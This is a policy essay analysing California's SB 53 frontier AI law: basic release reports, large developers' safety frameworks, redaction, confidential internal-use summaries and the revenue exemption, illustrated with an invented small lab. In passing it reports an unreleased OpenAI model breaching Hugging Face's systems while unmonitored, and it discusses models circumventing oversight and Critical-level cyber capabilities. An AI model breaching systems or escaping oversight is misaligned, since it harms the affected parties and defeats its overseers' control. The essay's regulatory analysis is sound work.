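Tamarack AI is an imaginary company with 60 employees and $40 million in revenue last year. It has trained a model called Tamarack 2 with 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a smaller frontier developer. It plans to post the weights for anyone to download. The following would be a complete release report, assuming that the last line covers all the general restrictions that the company imposes:

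> **Tamarack 2: Transparency Report**
>
> **Website:** (link to Tamarack AI's home page)
>
> **Contact:** the form on the home page
>
> **Release date:** 12 May 2026
>
> **Languages:** English, Spanish and Mandarin
>
> **Output:** text
>
> **Intended uses:** general assistance with writing, research and programming
>
> **Restrictions:** no unlawful use; no users under 18; no training of rival models on its outputs

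That is fewer than 60 words, and an employee could write it in ten minutes. The company could shorten it slightly by replacing the last line with "see our terms of service", but this would be riskier because the report must be one "containing" the restrictions, and a pointer to another document may not satisfy that.

Tamarack's report contains nothing false and omits nothing that the Act requires of a company its size. But a reader who wanted to know whether the model was dangerous would find none of the following:

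- whether anyone tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack
- the results, if anyone did
- whether anyone outside the company examined it
- what safeguards it has, and whether they survive once a user can alter the weights
- that the weights are available to download at all
- whether it can use tools or act without supervision
- how much compute went into it, and whether Tamarack built it on another company's model
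- how it differs from Tamarack 1
- whether the company had any rule for deciding that it was safe to release

Tamarack could publish the same 60-word report in three different cases. It might have spent four months testing the model and found nothing alarming. It might have done no safety tests. Or it might have found that the model could guide a novice through part of the work of making a pathogen, and released it anyway. Tamarack would not breach the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any of these cases, because the report contains no statement about that risk.

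The omissions are hard to reconcile with one of the arguments for the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis recalled how tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and presented release reports as a way to prevent the same thing in AI. That argument applies to the reports of large developers, which must summarise what the company's own assessments found, but not to the basic report, which the same analysis describes as "substantially narrower". A tobacco company reporting the same seven items would have disclosed facts such as its address and its product's release date and intended use, but not what it knew about lung cancer.

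The basic report still identifies a company that has released a frontier model, or believes it may have, and gives the public a way to contact it. This has some value because outsiders cannot name a single developer in the lower tier with confidence. Another California law may fill one gap by requiring developers to post documentation about training data when they make a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, according to the Legislature's digest. But anyone who wants to know about dangerous capabilities has to rely on the developer to volunteer the information.

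Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their disclosures. But if Tamarack described its tests carelessly and got something important wrong, it might breach the rule on misleading statements, a risk it would avoid by writing nothing about them. A cautious lawyer might well recommend the shorter report. Proposals for a longer mandatory list of disclosures would remove that choice.

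### Using a model card or system card instead

A model card or system card can serve as the release report because the Act accepts the required information "as part of a larger document". This fits existing practice. Anthropic, for example, says it already released detailed system cards with its new models.

A card counts only if it contains the required items. A card written for researchers might describe a hundred experiments but omit the languages the model supports and the company's contact details. It would not comply, even though it would be far more informative than Tamarack's report. The developer could fix this by listing the seven required facts in a short box on the first page, which would also save readers from searching a very long document for them.

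Under the Act's wording, a company that announces the release date in a blog post, lists the languages in its technical manual and puts the restrictions in its license has probably not complied, because the information is not together in one report or one larger document. Clifford Chance puts the rule more loosely, saying that developers may disclose the information through "alternative channels".

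The rule is also unclear about timing. A developer that publishes the seven items in a card "shall be deemed in compliance", but that sentence sets no deadline for the card. The better reading is that the card replaces the separate document but must meet the same deadline. A company might argue from the literal text that a card posted a month after launch is good enough, but this argument is weak because it would let any developer escape the deadline by calling its report a card.

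The Act also does not require a developer to label the card as its California report. OpenAI's framework equates its "Safety and Security Model Report" with the transparency report in SB 53, and says the company also publishes details in system cards or other reporting. Someone checking whether OpenAI has complied for a particular model may therefore have to read more than one document.

### What a developer may redact

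Developers may black out parts of the documents they publish under this section of the Act, including release reports and safety frameworks. A redaction must be "necessary" for one of these purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

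The developer makes this judgement without needing an official's approval. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is trying to protect, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Clifford Chance's summary mentions the need for a valid reason and the five-year retention period, but omits the duty to give the reason publicly. That duty helps readers most, because they learn that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is.

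A basic report contains very little to redact. The developer's website is already public, and anyone who uses the model can see which languages it writes in. A developer with a military customer might withhold one intended use, but it would have to print something like "One intended use removed to protect national security" and keep the unredacted text. Redaction matters much more for large developers, whose summaries of risk assessments may describe how someone got a model to help with a weapon.

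Smaller developers can keep such findings private more easily, by leaving them out of the report. The redaction rules apply to text that a developer removes from a published document, and a basic report does not have to include test results, so Tamarack would not need to mark or justify the omission. Since the five-year rule covers only redacted information, the company could also delete its test records the day after launch without breaching that rule.

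## What large developers must add

In addition to a report like Tamarack's, a large frontier developer must publish how it looks for catastrophic risk and what it found in each new model.

### The framework as a working document

A company writes a safety framework to decide how it will handle a dangerous model before it has one to sell. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability the company treats as dangerous. One threshold might be the ability to guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The company tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security around the weights. Then someone with the authority to block the release decides whether the remaining risk is low enough.

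Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics a framework must address. The table groups them by step, keeping the law's numbering, and shows how OpenAI handles them in its Frontier Governance Framework.

| Step | Topics in the Act | OpenAI's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | (1) Use of national and international standards and industry best practice; (2) defining thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
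| Test the model | (2) Assessing whether a model has reached a threshold; (5) use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | A set of tests before deployment, backed by expert and outside evaluation |
| Apply safeguards | (3) Mitigations that follow from the test results; (7) security of unreleased weights | Measures suited to the model's abilities; encryption, access controls and monitoring for the weights |
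| Decide | (4) Review of tests and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use; (9) internal governance; (10) risks from internal use | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels; advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Follow up | (8) Response to critical safety incidents; (6) updates to the framework | An incident response plan; a yearly assessment of the framework and a public changelog |

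The Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it sets no safety standard of its own. It does not forbid any abilities, require particular tests, or ban the release of a model that does badly. A developer could lawfully set its thresholds so high that none of its models ever reached one.

The Legislature left these choices to the companies partly because the companies know the technology best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the Act relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. According to the report, one choice California faces in implementing the Act is how detailed the frameworks should be.

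### From threshold to test

Most thresholds are described in words, and a developer has to turn them into something it can measure. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" means that only the difference the model makes counts. Similarly, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

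So it is not enough to show that a chatbot can recite a dangerous protocol. A direct test would give one group of novices the model and ordinary research tools, give another group only the tools, and have experts score how far each group got. OpenAI does not explain why it chose 2021 as the baseline, but that date keeps last year's chatbots out of the comparison. If they were included, each new model could look harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as helpful.

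Trials with people are slow, so developers rely heavily on faster proxy tests. OpenAI sets threshold scores for these tests in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached the next tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then weighs other evidence, including outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which human experts try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum, since better supporting software may later make the same weights more capable. OpenAI calls its final decision a "holistic judgment".

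This is a reasonable way to handle uncertain evidence, but outsiders can't easily check it. OpenAI does not publish the scores in its framework. It describes its cyber thresholds as "measurable", yet the top tier depends on words such as "many" and "hardened". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) similarly found that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework did not clearly map its thresholds to particular tests or scores, and SB 53 does not require such a mapping.

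### What it means to follow a framework

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, whereas before the Act a developer that ignored its safety policy was only breaking a promise. The Act requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and failure to comply with it carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

How tightly this binds a company depends on how the company words its framework. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. That is a firm rule, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It also says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which doesn't require it to consult any.

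Compliance can depend on a few words in a company's framework. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of failing to apply safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cyber risk. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate alone for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. A court enforcing SB 53 would have to settle similar disputes by interpreting a framework that the defendant wrote.

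The duty to comply also covers only the document that serves as the developer's framework under the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second policy outside it. Anthropic complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their safety commitments, which is true of commitments in the compliance framework. But Anthropic overhauled the voluntary policy in February 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The Act required no public justification for those changes unless they also altered the compliance framework, though Anthropic publishes a changelog for the voluntary policy anyway. The rule against misleading statements does cover both documents, because it applies to anything a developer says about how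 it manages catastrophic risk.

Making frameworks binding gives companies a reason to promise less. The research organisation GovAI considered this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February rewrite of its framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. SB 53 would let them do this, as long as they published the weaker version and gave a reason.

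A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act does not define "material", and no official has to approve the change or the justification.

Because a company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, it could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 10 June that the old threshold would have held back, and publish the change on 30 June. It might argue that it had complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The Act is probably better read as binding the company to the published version until it publishes another, since readers could not otherwise rely on any framework, but the Act does not settle the point. Readers might learn of the change earlier from the release report, which must summarise the assessments that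 the company made under its framework.

### The four summaries

Besides the seven basic items, a large developer's release report must contain summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model

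For the pathogen threshold, the company would explain how it tested the model, what the novices managed to do with it, and whether an outside laboratory ran or checked the trial. The last summary could cover the filters the company added and who approved the release. All of this is due by the day of deployment, like the basic items.

The Act sets no minimum length for a summary, and a developer only has to report tests that it ran under its framework. If the framework does not cover the risk that a model will help sabotage a power grid, the company can leave its research on that subject out of the report. The developer must describe the role of outside evaluators but does not have to use any. It could lawfully state that no third party assessed the model, though few companies would want to publish that.

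A developer can shorten an assessment by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. OpenAI's framework allows a related argument for models covered by European rules. A finding that a model is "similarly safe or safer" can excuse the company from updating a report. These comparisons save a lot of repeated testing, but a reader who wants the underlying evidence has to go back to the older model's card, and any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second.

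### Confidential reports on internal use

A company can cause harm with a model it has not released. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed several of its safety practices afterwards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped.

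A model used only internally does not need a release report, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable" schedule and notifies the Office in writing. The Act does not require the Office to agree to the new schedule.

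The public does not see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose internal assessments publicly, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of that requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office will publish anonymized information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, but this requirement does not cover internal-use summaries. Officials may also pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries.

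Some secrecy may be justified, because a summary might describe a weakness in a system that the company is still running. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the summaries are any good, or whether the Office does anything with them.

How much the Office receives also depends on how often a company assesses its internal models. The duty covers "any assessment" but does not require one. The framework should fill this gap, since topic 10 is the assessment and management of risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. OpenAI's statement of scope seems narrower, because it extends the company's risk process to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. That might not cover an employee who used an internal model to help design a weapon, which would be a catastrophic risk from internal use even if the model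 never escaped anyone's control.

### GPT-6 Astra, from threshold to system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its documents show how the steps work together. The relevant threshold is the third and highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. A model with suitable tools reaches this tier if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" on its own for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

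In August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. The term comes from the Preparedness Framework, which defines it in nearly the same words as the third tier. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI then had to protect the model and limit what customers could do with it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's tool use, and encryption of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The company decided to release Astra widely but to reserve its most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers at first, and to widen access for defensive work later.

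The matching result is at the front of the system card, where OpenAI (2026) calls Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every move. This closely matches the first half of the third tier. A reader can see which danger OpenAI was looking for, that it found the ability, and how it responded, whereas 60 words like Tamarack's would have told them only that Astra produces text.

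The card's overview gives the rating under the Preparedness Framework, but the document with legal force in California is the Frontier Governance Framework. To connect the two, a reader has to notice that "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework corresponds to the third tier in the Frontier Governance Framework.

The two frameworks also differ in what a rating leads to. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 review listed a halt to development among the Preparedness Framework's measures at the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework has no express rule on halting development at the third tier; its test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's legally binding commitment is therefore weaker on this point than its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and announced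 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

On 22 September, OpenAI updated the card to note that it had changed some of its alignment tests and to add Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on always-on agents powered by Astra. The card's changelog records these additions, so readers can tell them apart from what OpenAI published at launch.

### What it takes to produce these documents

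Writing a framework is the easy part. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a free template into the public domain, with sample wording and blank sections for risk analysis, safeguards and security. A lawyer and an engineer could probably turn it into a respectable document within a few weeks, but they could not produce the Astra result by filling in a template.

To support a claim about zero-day exploits, a developer needs evaluation staff who can build realistic targets and get the best performance out of the model. It also needs experienced hackers to confirm that an exploit works and that the flaw was previously unknown, because a model can convincingly describe an attack that would fail. The pathogen threshold calls for biologists instead, and perhaps a trial with volunteers. Outside testers need enough time with the model before launch, which may delay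 the release.

Security work is separate from testing and continues after the tests end. OpenAI's framework describes multi-party approval for access to weights, staff screening, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), outside audits and an incident response team. Someone must also weigh the evidence and have the authority to delay a profitable product. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on these decisions, and the company sends material changes to the framework to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

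Some safeguards also use a lot of computing power. The monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs examines the model's output token by token and adds roughly 20% to the compute, according to The Next Web. On a run of 10^26 operations, that would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimated Mistral used to train Mistral Large 2.

SB 53 requires almost none of this work directly. A large developer could comply by writing a framework that promises only a few automated tests and a meeting before launch, keeping those promises, and summarising the results in a page.

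## Arguments for and against sparing smaller developers the safety framework

Supporters of California's two tiers usually argue that a safety framework costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and that the largest companies build most of the dangerous models and reach most of the users. They also argue that every frontier developer should publish a few basic facts, because doing so costs almost nothing and lets the authorities see who is releasing what. Each claim is at least partly true, but not all of them support drawing the line at revenue.

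### The cost of a framework

A trial of whether a model can help novices make a pathogen costs about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The same is true of choosing thresholds and writing the framework. These costs therefore take a bigger share of a small company's income.

Suppose a respectable safety program costs $10 million a year, with $6 million for 20 specialists at $300,000 each and $4 million for computing time and outside testers. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 25% for Tamarack AI, the invented company with 60 employees and $40 million in revenue. Some costs grow with the company, since a developer with ten models has more to test than a developer with one, but the fixed part is probably large enough for the claim to hold.

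Those figures are only an illustration. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contains no estimate of compliance costs, and the business groups whose letter it quotes complained of "significant costs" without giving a number. Any single figure would be hard to trust because it would have to exclude work the company would have done anyway, and it would depend on how ambitious a framework the company chose to write. The cost might be a few weeks of a lawyer's time or tens of millions of dollars a year.

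That range weakens the argument for an exemption. If a small company may write a thin framework, the burden is slight. If it needs an expensive one because its model might be able to help with a weapon, the public has more reason to want the checks. A supporter of the exemption could answer that a thin framework does little for the public and still exposes the company to fines for breaking its own rules. The maximum penalty for a single violation, $1 million, is 2.5% of Tamarack's revenue. The business groups called that excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July 2025, would have given developers 30 days to fix minor violations. But these objections support gentler penalties, which the Legislature could have set without dropping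 the framework requirement.

Costs also depend on what a company already does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the final report of the governor's working group, points out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, which makes sharing it considerably cheaper. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. For these companies, the extra cost is mostly legal review and paperwork, while a small company starting from nothing would have to pay for the whole program.

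The mandate costs the least for large developers, whose practices it changes the least. According to a finding in AGORA's copy of the Act, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers" were reporting enough to protect the public. An exemption based on revenue may therefore excuse some of the developers whose practices most needed to change. The mandate is still useful for large companies. Anthropic warned that without it, laboratories could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programs to compete.

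### Where the dangerous models are

A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) describes SB 53's thresholds as designed to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the Act applies to "only a handful of actors". As far as outsiders can tell, those actors also have the most dangerous models. For example, OpenAI, which rated one of its models "Critical" for cyber ability, is one of the richest companies in the industry.

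A scarcity of small frontier developers would support the exemption less than it seems to. If almost no small company has a frontier model, the exemption leaves almost no dangerous models uncovered, but it also relieves almost nobody of a burden. Both the risk and the benefit grow with the number of companies in the lower tier. Supporters therefore can't consistently argue that the exemption is safe because the tier is empty and also that it is needed to protect the many struggling startups there.

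A safety framework that costs $10 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. For most models, that chance is probably already below 1%, so even a perfect framework would not be worth the money on that basis. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Nobody has measured how much frameworks reduce these chances. But whether a framework is worth its cost depends heavily on what the model can do, and the company's revenue is not a factor in this calculation.

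Revenue is some indication of reach, since a company that earns billions from a chatbot has many users, and some of them will try to misuse it. But the connection is loose. Tamarack could post its model's weights online for free, earn nothing from them and reach more people than a competitor with a paid service. And a model with no customers at all can still have its weights stolen or escape its developer's control.

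Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter, praising the exemptions because smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of small companies in general, but a smaller frontier developer has, by definition, already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started to do so. Among companies that meet that definition, there is no obvious reason to expect a poorer company's model to be much weaker than a richer one's.

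### Basic facts from every frontier developer

The claim that the basic report costs little is plainly right. An exemption would have saved Tamarack about ten minutes.

Another reason to limit what every developer must publish to facts is that compelling a company to speak can raise First Amendment problems. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold disclosure duties when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. A release date easily meets that description, but a company's judgement of whether its model could help with a biological weapon is more open to challenge. The Act nevertheless requires large developers to summarise such judgements.

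Still, low cost does not explain why the list stops at seven items. Tamarack could add a sentence, at almost no cost, reporting the results of any tests of its model for dangerous abilities or saying that it has run none. The argument from cost therefore supports a somewhat longer report for everyone, as long as the law requires companies only to disclose what they have done.

The basic report's usefulness to the authorities is less certain. In principle, the state could learn from it which companies might have to report a critical safety incident, and whom to contact if someone else reports one first. It could also help the Department of Technology, which must advise each year on whether the definitions cover the right developers. The number of companies in the lower tier is currently unknown, so a reliable count would be useful.

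But the companies have to identify themselves, because officials have no list of training runs that would show who is missing. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" when a company alone decides whether the policy covers it, and they cite earlier AI policy in New York as an example. California makes this problem worse for the lower tier by attaching no civil penalty to a missing report. A developer that wants customers to take it seriously will probably publish a report anyway, but one that would prefer to avoid attention can keep quiet at little risk.

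### Whether a company that can pay for 10^26 operations is small

A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 29 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. This fits the estimate from Senator Wiener's office that developers at this level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

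Tamarack 2 took twice as much compute, so at the same price its training cost about $280 million, or seven years of the company's revenue. Tamarack could not have covered that from sales, so its investors paid. Another $10 million for a safety program looks like a heavy burden relative to sales, but it would have added less than 4% to what the investors spent on the run. The training budget seems the better comparison because it shows how much the company can raise for something it thinks is important.

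The July version of the bill made this point in a draft finding, which said that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The committee's amendments that month appear to have deleted the finding, since the findings after it moved up a letter, and the enacted law does not contain it. The same amendments added the first revenue test. It would have been hard to keep both, because a revenue test would have had no one to exempt if the compute threshold already captured only rich companies.

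California's revenue threshold is also very high compared with ordinary small-business exemptions. The working group's report gives two examples from federal employment rules. Businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue don't meet one of the tests that trigger record-keeping duties, and businesses with ten or fewer employees don't have to keep certain workplace injury logs. SB 53 treats a company as smaller until its revenue passes $500 million, a thousand times the revenue figure in the federal test.

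A 60-person laboratory like Tamarack would find the heavier duties harder to meet than Google would. Hiring 20 safety specialists would increase its staff by a third, and people who can test a model for help with biological weapons are scarce. Its investors may have funded one training run without promising more money. These difficulties are better reasons to give a new developer some time, or to let it share evaluators with other companies, than to exempt it until its sales rise, however long that takes.

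The exemption could become easier to defend as computing power gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, the $140 million run would cost about $24 million after five years, and some companies that could afford it would be small in the ordinary sense. Their models would also be far behind the leading models by then. The exemption might also protect a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, if the law turns out to count the original developer's compute towards the company's total. Such a company could enter the lower tier after spending a few thousand dollars on training.

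The business groups worried about that second case. Their letter asked the Legislature to recognize the companies that adapt and build on foundation models, and to make clear that the original developer was not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. Fine-tuning companies have a much better claim to be small than a laboratory that trains a frontier model from scratch, but the Act's revenue threshold treats them alike.

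### The objection that risk follows the model

The business groups the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to dividing developers by revenue. In a joint letter in September 2025, after amendments had created the two tiers, they argued that small companies could build models as capable and risky as those of large developers, so the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They said they had taken the same position on SB 1047.

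The letter overstates the exemption. It says the bill covers models above the compute threshold only if their developers have at least $500 million in revenue, which leaves out the duties the bill places on smaller developers. The objection is still a good one, even though the groups represent large technology companies that stand to gain if smaller competitors carry the same burdens.

Suppose that Google and Tamarack each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and that both models can guide a novice through making the same pathogen. Google has to publish a framework, assess the model under it and summarise the results. Tamarack is exempt from these requirements because it earned less the year before, though it still has to publish information such as the languages its model supports. Its lower revenue would not reduce the harm to a victim of the pathogen.

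The smaller company's model may even be more dangerous. Tamarack has fewer people to protect the model's weights from theft and to notice when something goes wrong. It may also be under more pressure to release the model before its money runs out. Google's model would probably have more users and attract more attempts at misuse, so either model could be the more dangerous one, and a developer's revenue is a poor substitute for examining the model itself.

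In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Newsom made a similar complaint about a different threshold. Besides warning about smaller, specialized models, he criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. He was objecting to the use of model size, and the bill had no revenue test, so his objection counts against SB 53's compute threshold at least as much as against its revenue threshold. Removing the revenue threshold would not bring a specialized biology model under the Act, because such a model is not a foundation model. Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold but imposed far lighter requirements on developers above it.

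### What the working group warned against

Bommasani and colleagues in the working group cautioned more directly that generic thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as head count or revenue, "seem to be generally undesirable". They wrote that such a threshold could miss a small company that builds an influential and potentially risky model, and cited DeepSeek as proof. It could also cover an enormous company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI, because total revenue does not show how much of the business involves AI. They added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by some ordinary measures, such as head count.

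SB 53's compute test excludes most large companies outside the AI industry. An airline with $50 billion in revenue has not trained a frontier model if it only uses a chatbot for bookings or builds a modest model to predict when engines need repair, so its revenue does not matter under the Act. The main exception would be a large company that fine-tunes a frontier model, if the compute used in the original training counts towards the company's total.

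Even with the compute test, a small company with a powerful model does not need a safety framework. The compute test classifies Tamarack as a frontier developer, but the revenue test exempts it from the framework requirement. The working group's concern about such companies therefore still applies to the law the Legislature passed.

However, DeepSeek is a weaker example than either the working group or the business groups suggested. If its models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as outside analysts thought, DeepSeek would not have needed a safety framework even without the revenue threshold. Its success is evidence that a compute threshold can miss capable models. Evidence against the revenue threshold would have to come from a company with similarly modest sales that trained a model above the compute threshold.

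The committee relied on the working group when it proposed the revenue test in July. It quoted the group's view of compute as an initial filter and offered revenue as a second threshold to narrow the field. But the group had cautioned against developer-level thresholds, such as revenue, immediately before its passage on compute, so the committee responded to one of the group's warnings by going against another.

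The committee's choice has a reasonable defence. The working group objected to customary business measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and a revenue test that applies only after a company has trained a frontier model does not quite fit that description. The group also accepted that an exemption based on revenue or head count "may be appropriate" when the purpose is to encourage startups.

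It generally advised choosing a threshold that matches the rule's purpose. For rules meant to discourage misuse of dangerous abilities, it suggested sorting developers by how their models perform in tests of those abilities. For rules meant to reduce large-scale disruption, it suggested looking at a model's impact, such as its number of users. SB 53 is meant both to protect the public from catastrophes and to spare startups paperwork. Revenue suits only the second purpose, but the law uses it to determine which companies must explain how they are addressing catastrophic risks.

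### The Legislature's reply

The Act's findings acknowledge the objection. Finding (k) says the law should alert people to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Finding (n) concedes that smaller companies' models may one day be dangerous enough to need further legislation.

The phrase about smaller companies in finding (k) ends with "behind the frontier", which describes companies whose models are weaker than the best. The compute threshold already spares many such companies. Tamarack is small, but its model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model under the Act. Finding (k) therefore gives little support to an exemption for Tamarack today. It will support one more strongly if the threshold stays at 10^26 while leading models grow, because the lower tier will then contain companies that have fallen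 well behind.

Finding (n) addresses companies like Tamarack more directly, and it supports waiting. Waiting has some merit while the lower tier has few or no members, because lawmakers can see how frameworks work at companies that can afford them before extending the duty to others. Officials also have limited time to read what they receive. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the reporting duties on large developers, especially the regular summaries on internal use, could become a formality that buries useful information. If an office could not make use of reports from five large companies, adding reports from 20 small ones would not help.

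But waiting works only if someone notices the danger in time, and smaller developers do not have to tell anyone what their models can do. The state would probably learn of a problem from an incident or an employee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis describes a provision that would have helped a little. An Attorney General who determined that developers with fewer resources posed a substantial catastrophic risk would have had to tell the Legislature and propose a way to manage it. The enacted provisions on the Department of Technology's yearly review contain no equivalent duty. They focus on "well-resourced" developers and do not prompt the Department to ask whether a poorer developer's model is dangerous.

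A change would also take time. If the Legislature acted on the Department's first recommendations in its regular 2027 session, the new law would normally take effect at the start of 2028, more than two years after SB 53 passed. Before then, a lower-tier company could train and release several generations of models. Reason Foundation is not certain that the Department will persuade the Legislature at all.

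Finding (p) is also in some tension with the revenue threshold that sorts companies into tiers. According to the finding, collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This covers all frontier developers and ties the care they should take to risk rather than revenue, though it creates no duty.

Ziosi and her co-authors list "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

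### Laboratories with money but no sales

The revenue threshold works worst for a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that year before it had a product to sell. It would count as a frontier developer only if it used enough compute, but its funding shows that a laboratory can have great resources long before it has customers.

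A laboratory could spend $1 billion training a model and use it only for its own research. With no revenue and no outside users, it would not have to produce a safety framework, a release report or summaries of risk from internal use.

The usual case for sparing small companies does not fit this laboratory, which can afford safety specialists and is not trying to find customers. Having no customers reduces some dangers, since nobody outside the laboratory can ask the model for help with a weapon. But a thief could still take the weights, and the model could still escape the laboratory's control. The Hugging Face breach showed that this kind of danger can arise before a product launch.

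The exemption could also last five years or more for a laboratory that stays out of the market for three years and then needs two more to bring in over $500 million a year. Its models might be among the most capable in the world for much of that time.

The Act counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so the gap exists for independent laboratories, not subsidiaries. Laboratories with rich investors who do not control them still count as independent. A test based on spending would close much of the gap, since this laboratory's $1 billion in costs indicates its resources as well as $1 billion in sales would.

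### The incentive to stay below a line

Any threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it. US securities law provides some evidence of how they respond, because many disclosure and governance rules start to apply when a company's public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) passes a fixed amount.

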